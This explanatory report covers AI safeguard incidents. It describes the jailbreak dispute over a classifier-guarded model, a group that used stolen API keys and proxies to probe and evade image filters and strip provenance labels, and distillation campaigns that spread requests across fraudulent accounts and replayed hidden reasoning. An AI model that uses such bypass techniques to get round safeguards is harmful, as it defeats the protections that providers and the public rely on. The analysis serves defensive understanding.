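Searching for vulnerabilities appears in both the high-risk and low-risk categories, depending on what other companies' models can do. A vulnerability that only Fable can find is high-risk, but it becomes low-risk when competitors' models can find it too. This policy makes sense because blocking help that is freely available elsewhere mainly hurts defenders.

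This rule is hard for a classifier to apply, though. A request to check code for flaws looks the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a leading expert would spot. A classifier that reads the reply can identify the flaw the model found, but would still have to estimate whether other models could have found it.

### The safety margin

Anthropic handles such uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

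The margin also protects against jailbreaks, as a simplified model shows. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score, s, and blocks it if the score is at least τ. Suppose also that truly harmful requests have scores of H or more. The width of the margin is then

m = H − τ

A jailbreak that disguises a request lowers its score s by d. The request gets through if s − d < τ, so the attacker can get answers to requests with original scores below τ + d. These include harmful requests only if d is greater than m.

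For example, suppose H is 0.8 and d is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, the margin is 0.1, and the jailbreak unlocks requests with scores up to 0.9, including some harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin is 0.3, and the same jailbreak unlocks requests with scores only up to 0.7, which are probably all harmless. However, the classifier then also blocks every ordinary user whose request scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

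This picture is simplified, because harmful requests to a real classifier don't all lie above a single line. But it is roughly how Anthropic distinguishes a minor jailbreak, which reaches only into the margin, from a narrow harmful one or a universal one. At the end of June, the company classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor.

A wide margin also means that a user can get past the classifier and obtain only material from the margin. The safeguard has then failed to block a request it should have blocked, but the reply may do no harm. The dispute with the government came to centre on whether this should count as a serious failure.

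### Limits that users could not see

Another safeguard caused trouble first. Anthropic planned to make Fable's responses worse, without users being able to tell, when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes this plan, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card, the technical document it published with the model.

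The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the system card's examples as the initial training of models, the computing infrastructure for training, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic chose not to switch models in these cases, so Fable itself would answer, but less effectively.

Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's defence that the restriction "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals using Claude to build competing models, especially in China. Secrecy would help hinder these rivals, because a competitor who sees only a mediocre answer, rather than a block, may not try rewording the request or using another company's model. The same argument applies to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Anthropic had made those fallbacks visible from the start.

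Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics also worried that a university group using Fable to write code for a new training method might get poor code and wrongly conclude that the method didn't work. The decoy answers that Zhao and colleagues proposed have the same drawback.

In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, arguing that it would leave Anthropic free to advance while slowing others down. He suggested the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for advanced AI development but would give everyone else access.

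On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that it would give API customers a reason. It also warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of restrictions.

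The change let users see the classifier's mistakes and complain about them, though it left the restriction in place. Attackers can also learn from visible blocks, as they can from refusals, but visibility seems worth that risk when a restriction affects ordinary programming and research.

### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny said an elaborate method involving several AI agents had produced useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny published screenshots and what was said to be the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

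Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that persuading a model to continue after it has refused is a known weakness of nearly all language models, but that the strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model. It also said that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information available in public sources.

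The fallback makes such claims harder to check. A tester who doesn't notice that Opus 4.8 answered instead may attribute its answer to Fable. This could explain the outputs that Anthropic said came from another model. Adversa AI had similar difficulty identifying which GPT-5 model had replied.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Microsoft defines jailbreaks broadly enough to include getting past a model's refusals, while Anthropic, in its reply, reserved the term for techniques that give meaningful help with dangerous activities. Anthropic's defence is weaker for some subjects than others. Anthropic doesn't list psychological manipulation among the subjects covered by Fable's new classifiers, so the model's own refusals may be the main protection there.

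Anthropic said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material. Anthropic is the only source for both this finding and the assessment of the screenshots.

### Amazon's report and the government's order

Researchers at Amazon made the claim that led to the shutdown, and there is no indication that it was connected to Pliny's. Their prompts had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

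Amazon was an unusual source for such a report. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, its main cloud provider, and a direct competitor. These interests conflict, so they don't show whether Amazon had a motive to exaggerate. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about them. One of Politico's sources suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

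Accounts of the following day conflict over how much warning Anthropic received. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and hadn't previously heard of any national security threat. The 90 minutes may have begun after the talks failed, but that wouldn't fully reconcile the two accounts.

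At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls, which are legal limits on supplying technology to foreigners. The controls prohibited any foreign national, including Anthropic employees who weren't US citizens, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

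### Why everyone lost access

The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

Checking each customer's identity documents wouldn't have been enough to comply with an order based on nationality, because the customer is often a company with its own users. Even if Anthropic had known that the homework site's owner was American, it wouldn't have known the pupils' nationalities, or even how many pupils there were. The site's owner might not have known either. The access control system had never collected this information.

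The order also fit the reported problem poorly. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and the restriction would have locked out legitimate foreign security researchers. It would make more sense if officials were mainly worried about a foreign government. Semafor, as reported by Financial Express, said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials had never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations and that it blocks use of its products from inside China.

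### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic mainly argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In tests it reported on 30 June, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos.

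If these results are right, they are strong evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless in themselves. But the results are Anthropic's own, and they depend on how it ran the tests. A flaw is easier to find when someone has already pointed to the right piece of code, so a fair comparison would give the weaker models the same material and amount of guidance as Fable. Anthropic said it had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, but it didn't say that either had confirmed the comparison.

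Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. In its first statement, on the day of the order, the company said that requests to read some code and fix its flaws had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, it added the exploit demonstration to its account but still called the behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

That description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own categories, which class exploit writing as high-risk and list automatic exploit generation as something Fable should block. The work may well have been routine, since defenders do write small demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real, but it was still of a kind that Fable was supposed to refuse.

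David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, criticised Anthropic's conduct in a post quoted by IBTimes UK. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that when the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model, "Dario refused". Sacks thought it inconsistent for a company that emphasises safety to dismiss a jailbreak as not serious. Amodei had told officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass.

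Anthropic was judging partly by what the technique had produced, while the officials could reasonably look at what it suggested about the safeguards. Fable and Mythos share the same model, so the safeguards were the only reason to consider Fable safe for the public. If a partner could get past them within days, somebody else might get further.

The margin model partly addresses this worry. Nobody had publicly shown a universal jailbreak, and a small bypass into the margin doesn't show that an attacker can reach the harmful region beyond it. But the bypass also doesn't show how much further an attacker would have to go. Anthropic's broader objection seems stronger. Every current model has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one justifies a recall would, as the company argued, stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models through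 a clear legal process based on technical facts.

### A new classifier

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Access through other companies' cloud services was to follow.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique over 99% of the time, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

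The figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how much it varied the wording in its test. An attacker can also try again, although many flags from one account should attract attention.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more. By its own account, it had widened the margin to block work that it considered routine. The extra false positives may have been acceptable in exchange for getting the model back, but the wider margin is weak evidence that the model had become much safer.

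The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined the safeguards before and after the change. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended.

In its announcement, Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This would be an important independent judgement, particularly about the old safeguards, but readers would need CAISI's test methods and results to assess it. The government's decision to lift the controls shows that officials were satisfied with the outcome, but not whether the new classifier, the tests or Anthropic's other promises persuaded them.

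Those promises included earlier government access to powerful models and their safeguards, and help from Anthropic's technical staff in testing them. Anthropic also began developing a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that companies and governments would have an agreed way to decide when a finding requires action.

### Fewer blocks in later versions

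Since the summer, Anthropic has mostly tried to reduce false positives. The table shows the changes it reported, each compared with the version before.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New classifier in Fable 5 | No change reported | More false positives |
| 7 August | New biology classifier in Fable 5 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No change reported |
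| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 85% fewer interventions | Roughly 60% fewer per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer blocks | About 60% fewer blocks |

To reduce false positives in the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained it. In terms of the earlier formula, harmless requests then received lower scores, so the threshold could stay where it was. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false positives, but it would have narrowed the margin and made jailbreaks easier.

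After this update, Fable could answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research. As an example of useful research that closely resembles dangerous work, it cited captopril, a blood pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

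Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the figures for Fable 5.1. The 85% reduction in biology blocks is probably the August result, not a second cut of the same size. If so, and if the measurements are comparable, Fable 5.2 had about 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, of the biology blocks that Fable 5 had at launch.

Commercial pressure may have contributed to these changes. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

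Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports 55% fewer blocks overall for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. If cyber and biology were the only categories, reductions of 60% in cyber blocks and 40% in biology blocks would mean that cyber accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). Flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Professionals whose work triggers the classifiers can apply for versions with fewer restrictions.

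Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, but its statement is the only support for this claim. Evidence would have to come from people attacking both versions under the same conditions. A count of blocks can't confirm the claim, because it includes correct blocks as well as false ones.

Anthropic has also relaxed its 30-day data retention rule, one of the safeguards that supplement its classifiers. It is developing a system that would run automated safety monitoring on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention or this monitoring. For these customers, safety depends more on the classifiers catching attacks as they happen.

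## Storm-2139: stolen keys resold as access without safeguards

In the summer of 2024, people who weren't customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service used it to make thousands of forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. The service sells OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft says a group it calls Storm-2139 got hold of paying customers' API keys, built tools around them and resold the access. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* calls this kind of theft by its common name, LLMjacking.

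Nearly everything known about the case comes from Microsoft, which sued the group in December 2024. Its filings contain allegations rather than a court's findings.

### What the buyers got

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two tools. One was a program with a simple form that let buyers request images without writing code. The other was a reverse proxy, a server that passes messages between users and a service. When a buyer described an image, the tools sent the description to Azure with a stolen key, so the request appeared to come from the key's owner. The proxy then returned the result to the buyer.

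Azure's filters were still running, checking both requests and results for hate, sex, violence and self-harm. Azure also rewrites image requests to make them safer. The complaint says that the program tried to prevent this rewriting and reported when the filters rejected a request, which helped the defendants find ways around them. The buyers therefore got a filtered model and a way to look for gaps in its filters without risking an account of their own.

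The tools could also delete the hidden label that Azure attaches to each image to show where it came from. This would make an image harder to trace once it had spread.

### The defendants and the lawsuit

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a blog post of 27 February 2025, divides the group into creators, providers and users. Creators developed the tools. Providers modified and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and users made the images. The amended complaint names four people:

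| Defendant | Alias | Apparent residence | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Fiz | Iran | Controlled the image program's website and source code, and had stolen Azure keys |
| Ricky Yuen | cg-dot | Hong Kong | Maintained a version of the proxy for Google's cloud, and had what appeared to be stolen Google keys |
| Alan Krysiak | Drago | United Kingdom | Had stolen credentials and a version of the proxy for Azure and other companies' AI services |
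| Phát Phùng Tấn | Asakuri | Vietnam | Had stolen credentials and a similar version of the proxy |

Microsoft also sued an unnamed person in Austria and seven unnamed users. It dropped its claims against someone in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again.

Four of the seven users allegedly made abusive images of celebrities. The other three had unlawful access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, so they may just have wanted a cheap model. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a message to Microsoft's lawyers about a seller who offered Azure access for over $100.

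Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to 19 December 2024. Microsoft filed the original complaint under seal, so the defendants couldn't read it at first. The federal court in eastern Virginia issued two pretrial orders, a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. After the court made the filings public in January, some members of the group blamed each other, and others posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online.

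The seizure probably did less to stop the misuse than cancelling the keys did. Microsoft said the group's access would have continued beyond September 2024, about three months before the lawsuit, if the company hadn't cancelled and replaced the affected customers' credentials. The image program also didn't need a central website to run, so anyone who already had a copy could keep it.

In February 2025, Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline with entries up to June 2026, lists the group as FizzDogg and mentions no judgment, arrest or sentence. The timeline does record later arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other groups, so the omission is some evidence that Storm-2139's members haven't been arrested or imprisoned. The evidence is weak because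 a criminal investigation can stay secret for years.

### Why a key is weak proof of identity

An Azure API key is a random string of 52 letters and digits. Even if the letters were all one case, there would be about 10^81 possible keys, so nobody will guess one. But a copied key works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the copying because they still have their key.

Suppose the homework site's programmer publishes code and forgets to remove the key. A stranger copies the key and starts making images with it. The provider has no reason to think the requests come from anyone but the homework site.

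Microsoft gives two slightly different accounts of how the group got its keys. Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, which announced the lawsuit, says the group scraped exposed credentials from public websites. In the amended complaint, Microsoft says it doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys. Thieves run programs that search published code for keys, but they can also steal keys by breaking into systems. At least one defendant had previously been active on a site that trades in stolen data.

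The theft also undermines how Microsoft reviews misuse. Azure's abuse monitoring measures how often harmful content appears in each customer's traffic and how severe it is. If Microsoft's reviewers confirm abuse, they email the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Continued or severe abuse can lead to suspension.

When a key is stolen, that email goes to the homework site, where it may be useful as the first sign of the theft. But if Microsoft suspends the account, the pupils lose their service and the thief moves on to another key.

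A thief with several keys can also spread the evidence across accounts. Sixty flags a day on one account would be an obvious pattern, but spread over 20 stolen keys they add only three a day to each victim's record, which might look like ordinary false positives on a busy site.

A stolen key may also give the thief privileges that Microsoft grants only after a review. Some approved customers can turn down the filters or switch off abuse monitoring, in which case Microsoft doesn't store their requests and results. A thief using one of their keys would face weaker filters or leave less evidence behind. The complaint doesn't say that Storm-2139 used such an account.

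### What the theft costs

The defendants allegedly meant to use up credit that the victims had paid for. Microsoft says they stole keys from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but its complaint doesn't give the number of victims or the total loss. Microsoft puts its own losses at well over $5,000 in a year, but $5,000 is a legal threshold for one of its claims, so the figure is little help in estimating the real cost.

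Microsoft also asks for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its protections, as an alternative to proving its actual losses. For 2,500 acts, this would total $500,000 to $6.25 million under a single claim, which is a possible penalty rather than an estimate of losses.

One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy with over 3,500 users and suggested that its operators might have stolen millions from Azure. The sender was trying to direct attention to other people, so the figures need independent support. None of this shows how common model key theft is, although the proxy versions built for other companies' services suggest that the problem extends well beyond Azure.

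The most that one victim can lose is easier to work out:

loss = min(r · T, B)

Here r is the value of the thief's daily use, T is the number of days the key keeps working, and B is the most the account can spend. Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and dates the group's activity from 26 July to at least 17 September, or 53 days. If a thief uses $500 a day, a key that worked for all 53 days would cost its owner $26,500 without a spending limit, while a key cancelled after one day would cost $500.

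Microsoft doesn't explain why the activity continued for so long after the discovery. The company may have been investigating before it acted, or the group may have kept finding new keys.

A spending limit lowers B, but a monthly limit resets each month. With a limit of $2,000, the thief could have used $6,000 over July, August and September. Where the monthly limit rises with past spending, as at OpenAI, an established customer's key is also worth more to a thief.

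### Credentials that are harder to steal

The simplest way to reduce T is to use credentials that expire. Azure also accepts short-lived tokens from Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service. If the homework site's programmer had accidentally published one of these, it would probably have expired before a stranger found it. Short-lived tokens would have stopped the group from using credentials left in old public code.

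But the site's software needs a way to get new tokens, and if it uses a permanent secret, a thief can steal that instead. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes a later attack on an Azure customer in which the attacker used two service principals, identities that belong to software rather than people. Azure issued five tokens to one of them during the attack. A secret for one of the identities had appeared in a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub, though Microsoft couldn't confirm that the attacker got in this way. Asking employees for a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone, doesn't help here because the software logs in by itself.

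Tying a key to the customer's network would probably have been the most effective defence against Storm-2139. If Azure had accepted the homework site's key only from the site's own servers, requests from the group's proxy would have failed. The group would have had to break into those servers and send its requests from there. Customers can also do without a key if the cloud platform confirms which program is making a request, so the programmer has no secret to publish by mistake.

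Both methods take some work to set up, and they suit software that runs in a known place better than software on a developer's laptop. Microsoft advises customers to use Entra ID for software in regular use, but plain keys are the default for most Azure services. Many small customers will presumably keep the default, so changing it might prevent more thefts than more advice would.

Limiting each key's permissions is another inexpensive precaution. The homework site may need only a text model. A key limited to text models would have been useless to people who wanted to make images, though someone else could still have used it to generate text.

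### Finding the theft and limiting the damage

Providers and code-sharing sites can search published code for keys, as thieves do, but they have to find a leaked key first and cancel it quickly. If they only email a warning and nobody reads it, the key still works. Scanning would have helped with the keys that the group found on public websites, but it couldn't have found keys taken in a break-in. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the group's keys came from each source.

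Alerts on unusual use don't depend on how a key was stolen. For example, they could flag an account that had only been used to answer homework questions if it suddenly produced hundreds of images for a server in another country. A large company with many products would be harder to monitor because its normal traffic varies more.

An alert is also more useful when the damage happens slowly. In the attack that Biometric Update describes, the main series of deletions took about seven minutes, so a person who read an alert an hour later could only have started repairs. Storm-2139's image generation went on for weeks, so an alert that led a customer to replace a key within a day would have prevented most of the misuse of that key.

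Spending limits protect the victim's money much better than they protect the people in the images. If an image cost five cents, a monthly limit of $100 would allow 2,000 images, and a thief with 20 such keys could make 40,000. Once the thief reached the limit, the pupils would also lose access to the homework site until the next month. A provider could reduce this problem by giving images a separate limit.

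Of these defences, only filters that the key holder can't switch off work without knowing who sent a request. Microsoft already let only approved customers fully control Azure's filters, and the filters evidently rejected some of the group's requests. They still missed thousands of images, so making them compulsory wouldn't have been enough. Azure would also have needed filters that were harder to get around, and a way to stop the contents of a request from interfering with how it was rewritten. Better filters would also work against someone who opens an account under a false identity, whereas better protection for keys wouldn't, because that person uses their own key.

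## False accounts and vetted users: deciding who may use a model

A company that can't buy access to a model openly can open thousands of accounts under false names. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 23 February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies wanted the exchanges to improve their own models.

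Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It takes far less time and money than developing the same abilities independently, and AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Most requests in such a campaign look harmless individually, so a model has little reason to refuse them. Anthropic worries that a model distilled from the responses is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with nearly every subject, but the evidence is Anthropic's own research, and the company has a commercial reason to oppose copying.

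### Tracing accounts to companies

The three campaigns in the February disclosure differed greatly in size:

| Company | Exchanges | What it collected | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, image analysis | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
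| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as when and from where someone sent it. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

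Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but it described the metadata without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Showing that accounts belong together is easier than showing who is behind them, especially when a reseller carries several customers' traffic. In September, Anthropic reported that some accounts in a network used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

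By then, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic also counted over 23 million from Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days.

Moonshot and DeepSeek had also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, according to Anthropic. The customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek models, but Claude wrote the replies. The companies kept at least some of the exchanges for training, so the same traffic can serve both ordinary resale and distillation.

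### Why a limit per account fails

Suppose a provider limits each account to 200 requests a day, and a distiller wants to send 100,000 a day. The distiller needs only 500 accounts. With 5,000 accounts, each would send only 20 requests a day, as many as a keen student might. If the provider cut the limit to 10, the student would run out before finishing their homework, while the distiller could continue with 10,000 accounts. Anthropic says one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

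The real campaigns differed in how heavily they used each account. The first row of this table comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The other rows come from Anthropic's September disclosure. The averages are approximate and assume that every account was active every day.

| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
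|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

A request limit might have caught Alibaba's activity on its busiest day, but it probably wouldn't have caught Moonshot's six requests per account. The two Alibaba rows cover overlapping periods, so their totals shouldn't be added.

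Resellers make limits even less useful. A reseller, or "transfer station", opens many accounts, replaces any that the provider closes, and sells access to people the provider doesn't serve. It mixes their requests, so one account may carry both a novelist's questions and a small part of a distillation campaign.

A company can also get a model's outputs without an account. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, probably to collect such transcripts itself. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

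### Signals that link accounts

A provider can instead look for accounts that behave as if one person controlled them. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Tens of thousands of variations of a prompt from hundreds of accounts are suspicious even if the prompt itself is ordinary, such as one that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst.

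No single signal is proof, but several can be persuasive together. If the signals are independent, their effect on the odds that two accounts have the same operator is

odds after = odds before · r(1) · r(2) · r(3)

Each r is the number of times more often a signal occurs in linked pairs of accounts than in unrelated pairs. Suppose the odds that two accounts are linked are one to a million before the provider looks at any evidence. Both accounts use the same payment card (r = 10,000), are active at the same times (r = 20) and send nearly identical prompts (r = 50). The odds become ten to one. Without the shared card, they would be one to a thousand.

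These numbers are invented, but they show why distillers try to remove the most informative signals. Alibaba's operators allegedly used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Timing and similar prompts are harder to hide because they result from the distillation work. They also become more informative when a provider compares hundreds of accounts instead of two.

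But the signals aren't fully independent. Thirty pupils with their own accounts might ask about the same geometry proof from the same school network in the same half hour. Multiplying the ratios for these three signals would greatly overstate the evidence against the pupils, because a single lesson explains all three. The provider also has to look at the volume of requests and at what the accounts do over the following week.

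*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, also suggests that providers look for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price, and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use. The agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

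Closing linked accounts one by one achieves little. When Anthropic banned almost 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network first so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts, although the campaign may continue during the investigation.

### Raising the price of an account

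Anthropic can also require people to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The effect depends on how much work a distiller gets from an account before losing it. Apart from the fees for using the model, each request costs

c / (L · T)

where c is the cost of opening an account, L is the number of requests it sends per day, and T is the number of days before the provider closes it. The figures below are again invented.

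| Defence | c | L | T | Added cost of 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 | 100 | 10 | $200 |
| Limit cut to a fifth | $2 | 20 | 10 | $1,000 |
| Accounts linked and closed within a day | $2 | 100 | 1 | $2,000 |
| Identity check | $50 | 100 | 10 | $5,000 |
| Identity check and closure within a day | $50 | 100 | 1 | $50,000 |

The two measures multiply each other's effect, and neither stops a legitimate customer from using the model heavily. A lower limit affects every heavy user every day, while an identity check mainly bothers people once, and fewer of them if the provider checks only suspicious accounts.

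A check still shows only who opened the account. A real person can pass it and sell the access, and a thief with a stolen key can use an account whose owner has already passed. $50,000 may not do much to deter a large company either, so these measures probably work best against smaller distillers.

### Making the answers less useful

The three agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that training on those answers is less useful. This has the same drawback for innocent customers as the hidden restriction that Anthropic had planned for Fable 5. The agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so the intended targets would be the most likely to notice the changes.

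Anthropic has concentrated on hiding the model's reasoning, which is especially valuable for training because it shows how to reach an answer. Claude returns a summary and an encrypted reference instead of the full reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by replaying the references in new sessions. A cryptographer's blog post described the same weakness.

Another company tried to extract the reasoning with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. As with stolen keys, spreading the attempts over many accounts would make them harder to spot.

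Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead attackers to use others. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, first tried to collect Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity. Anthropic says its safeguards made these attempts less productive, and Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. A distiller can choose among all the models on the market, much as a jailbreaker might choose among the models behind a router.

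### How the accused replied

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who said the allegations reflected anxiety about technological dominance and were meant to hold back China's progress. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

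The US government had meanwhile taken up the accusations. In April, a White House memo warned that distillation let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, the memo's author, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model and of switching rapidly between access methods to avoid detection. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country's progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, 2026).

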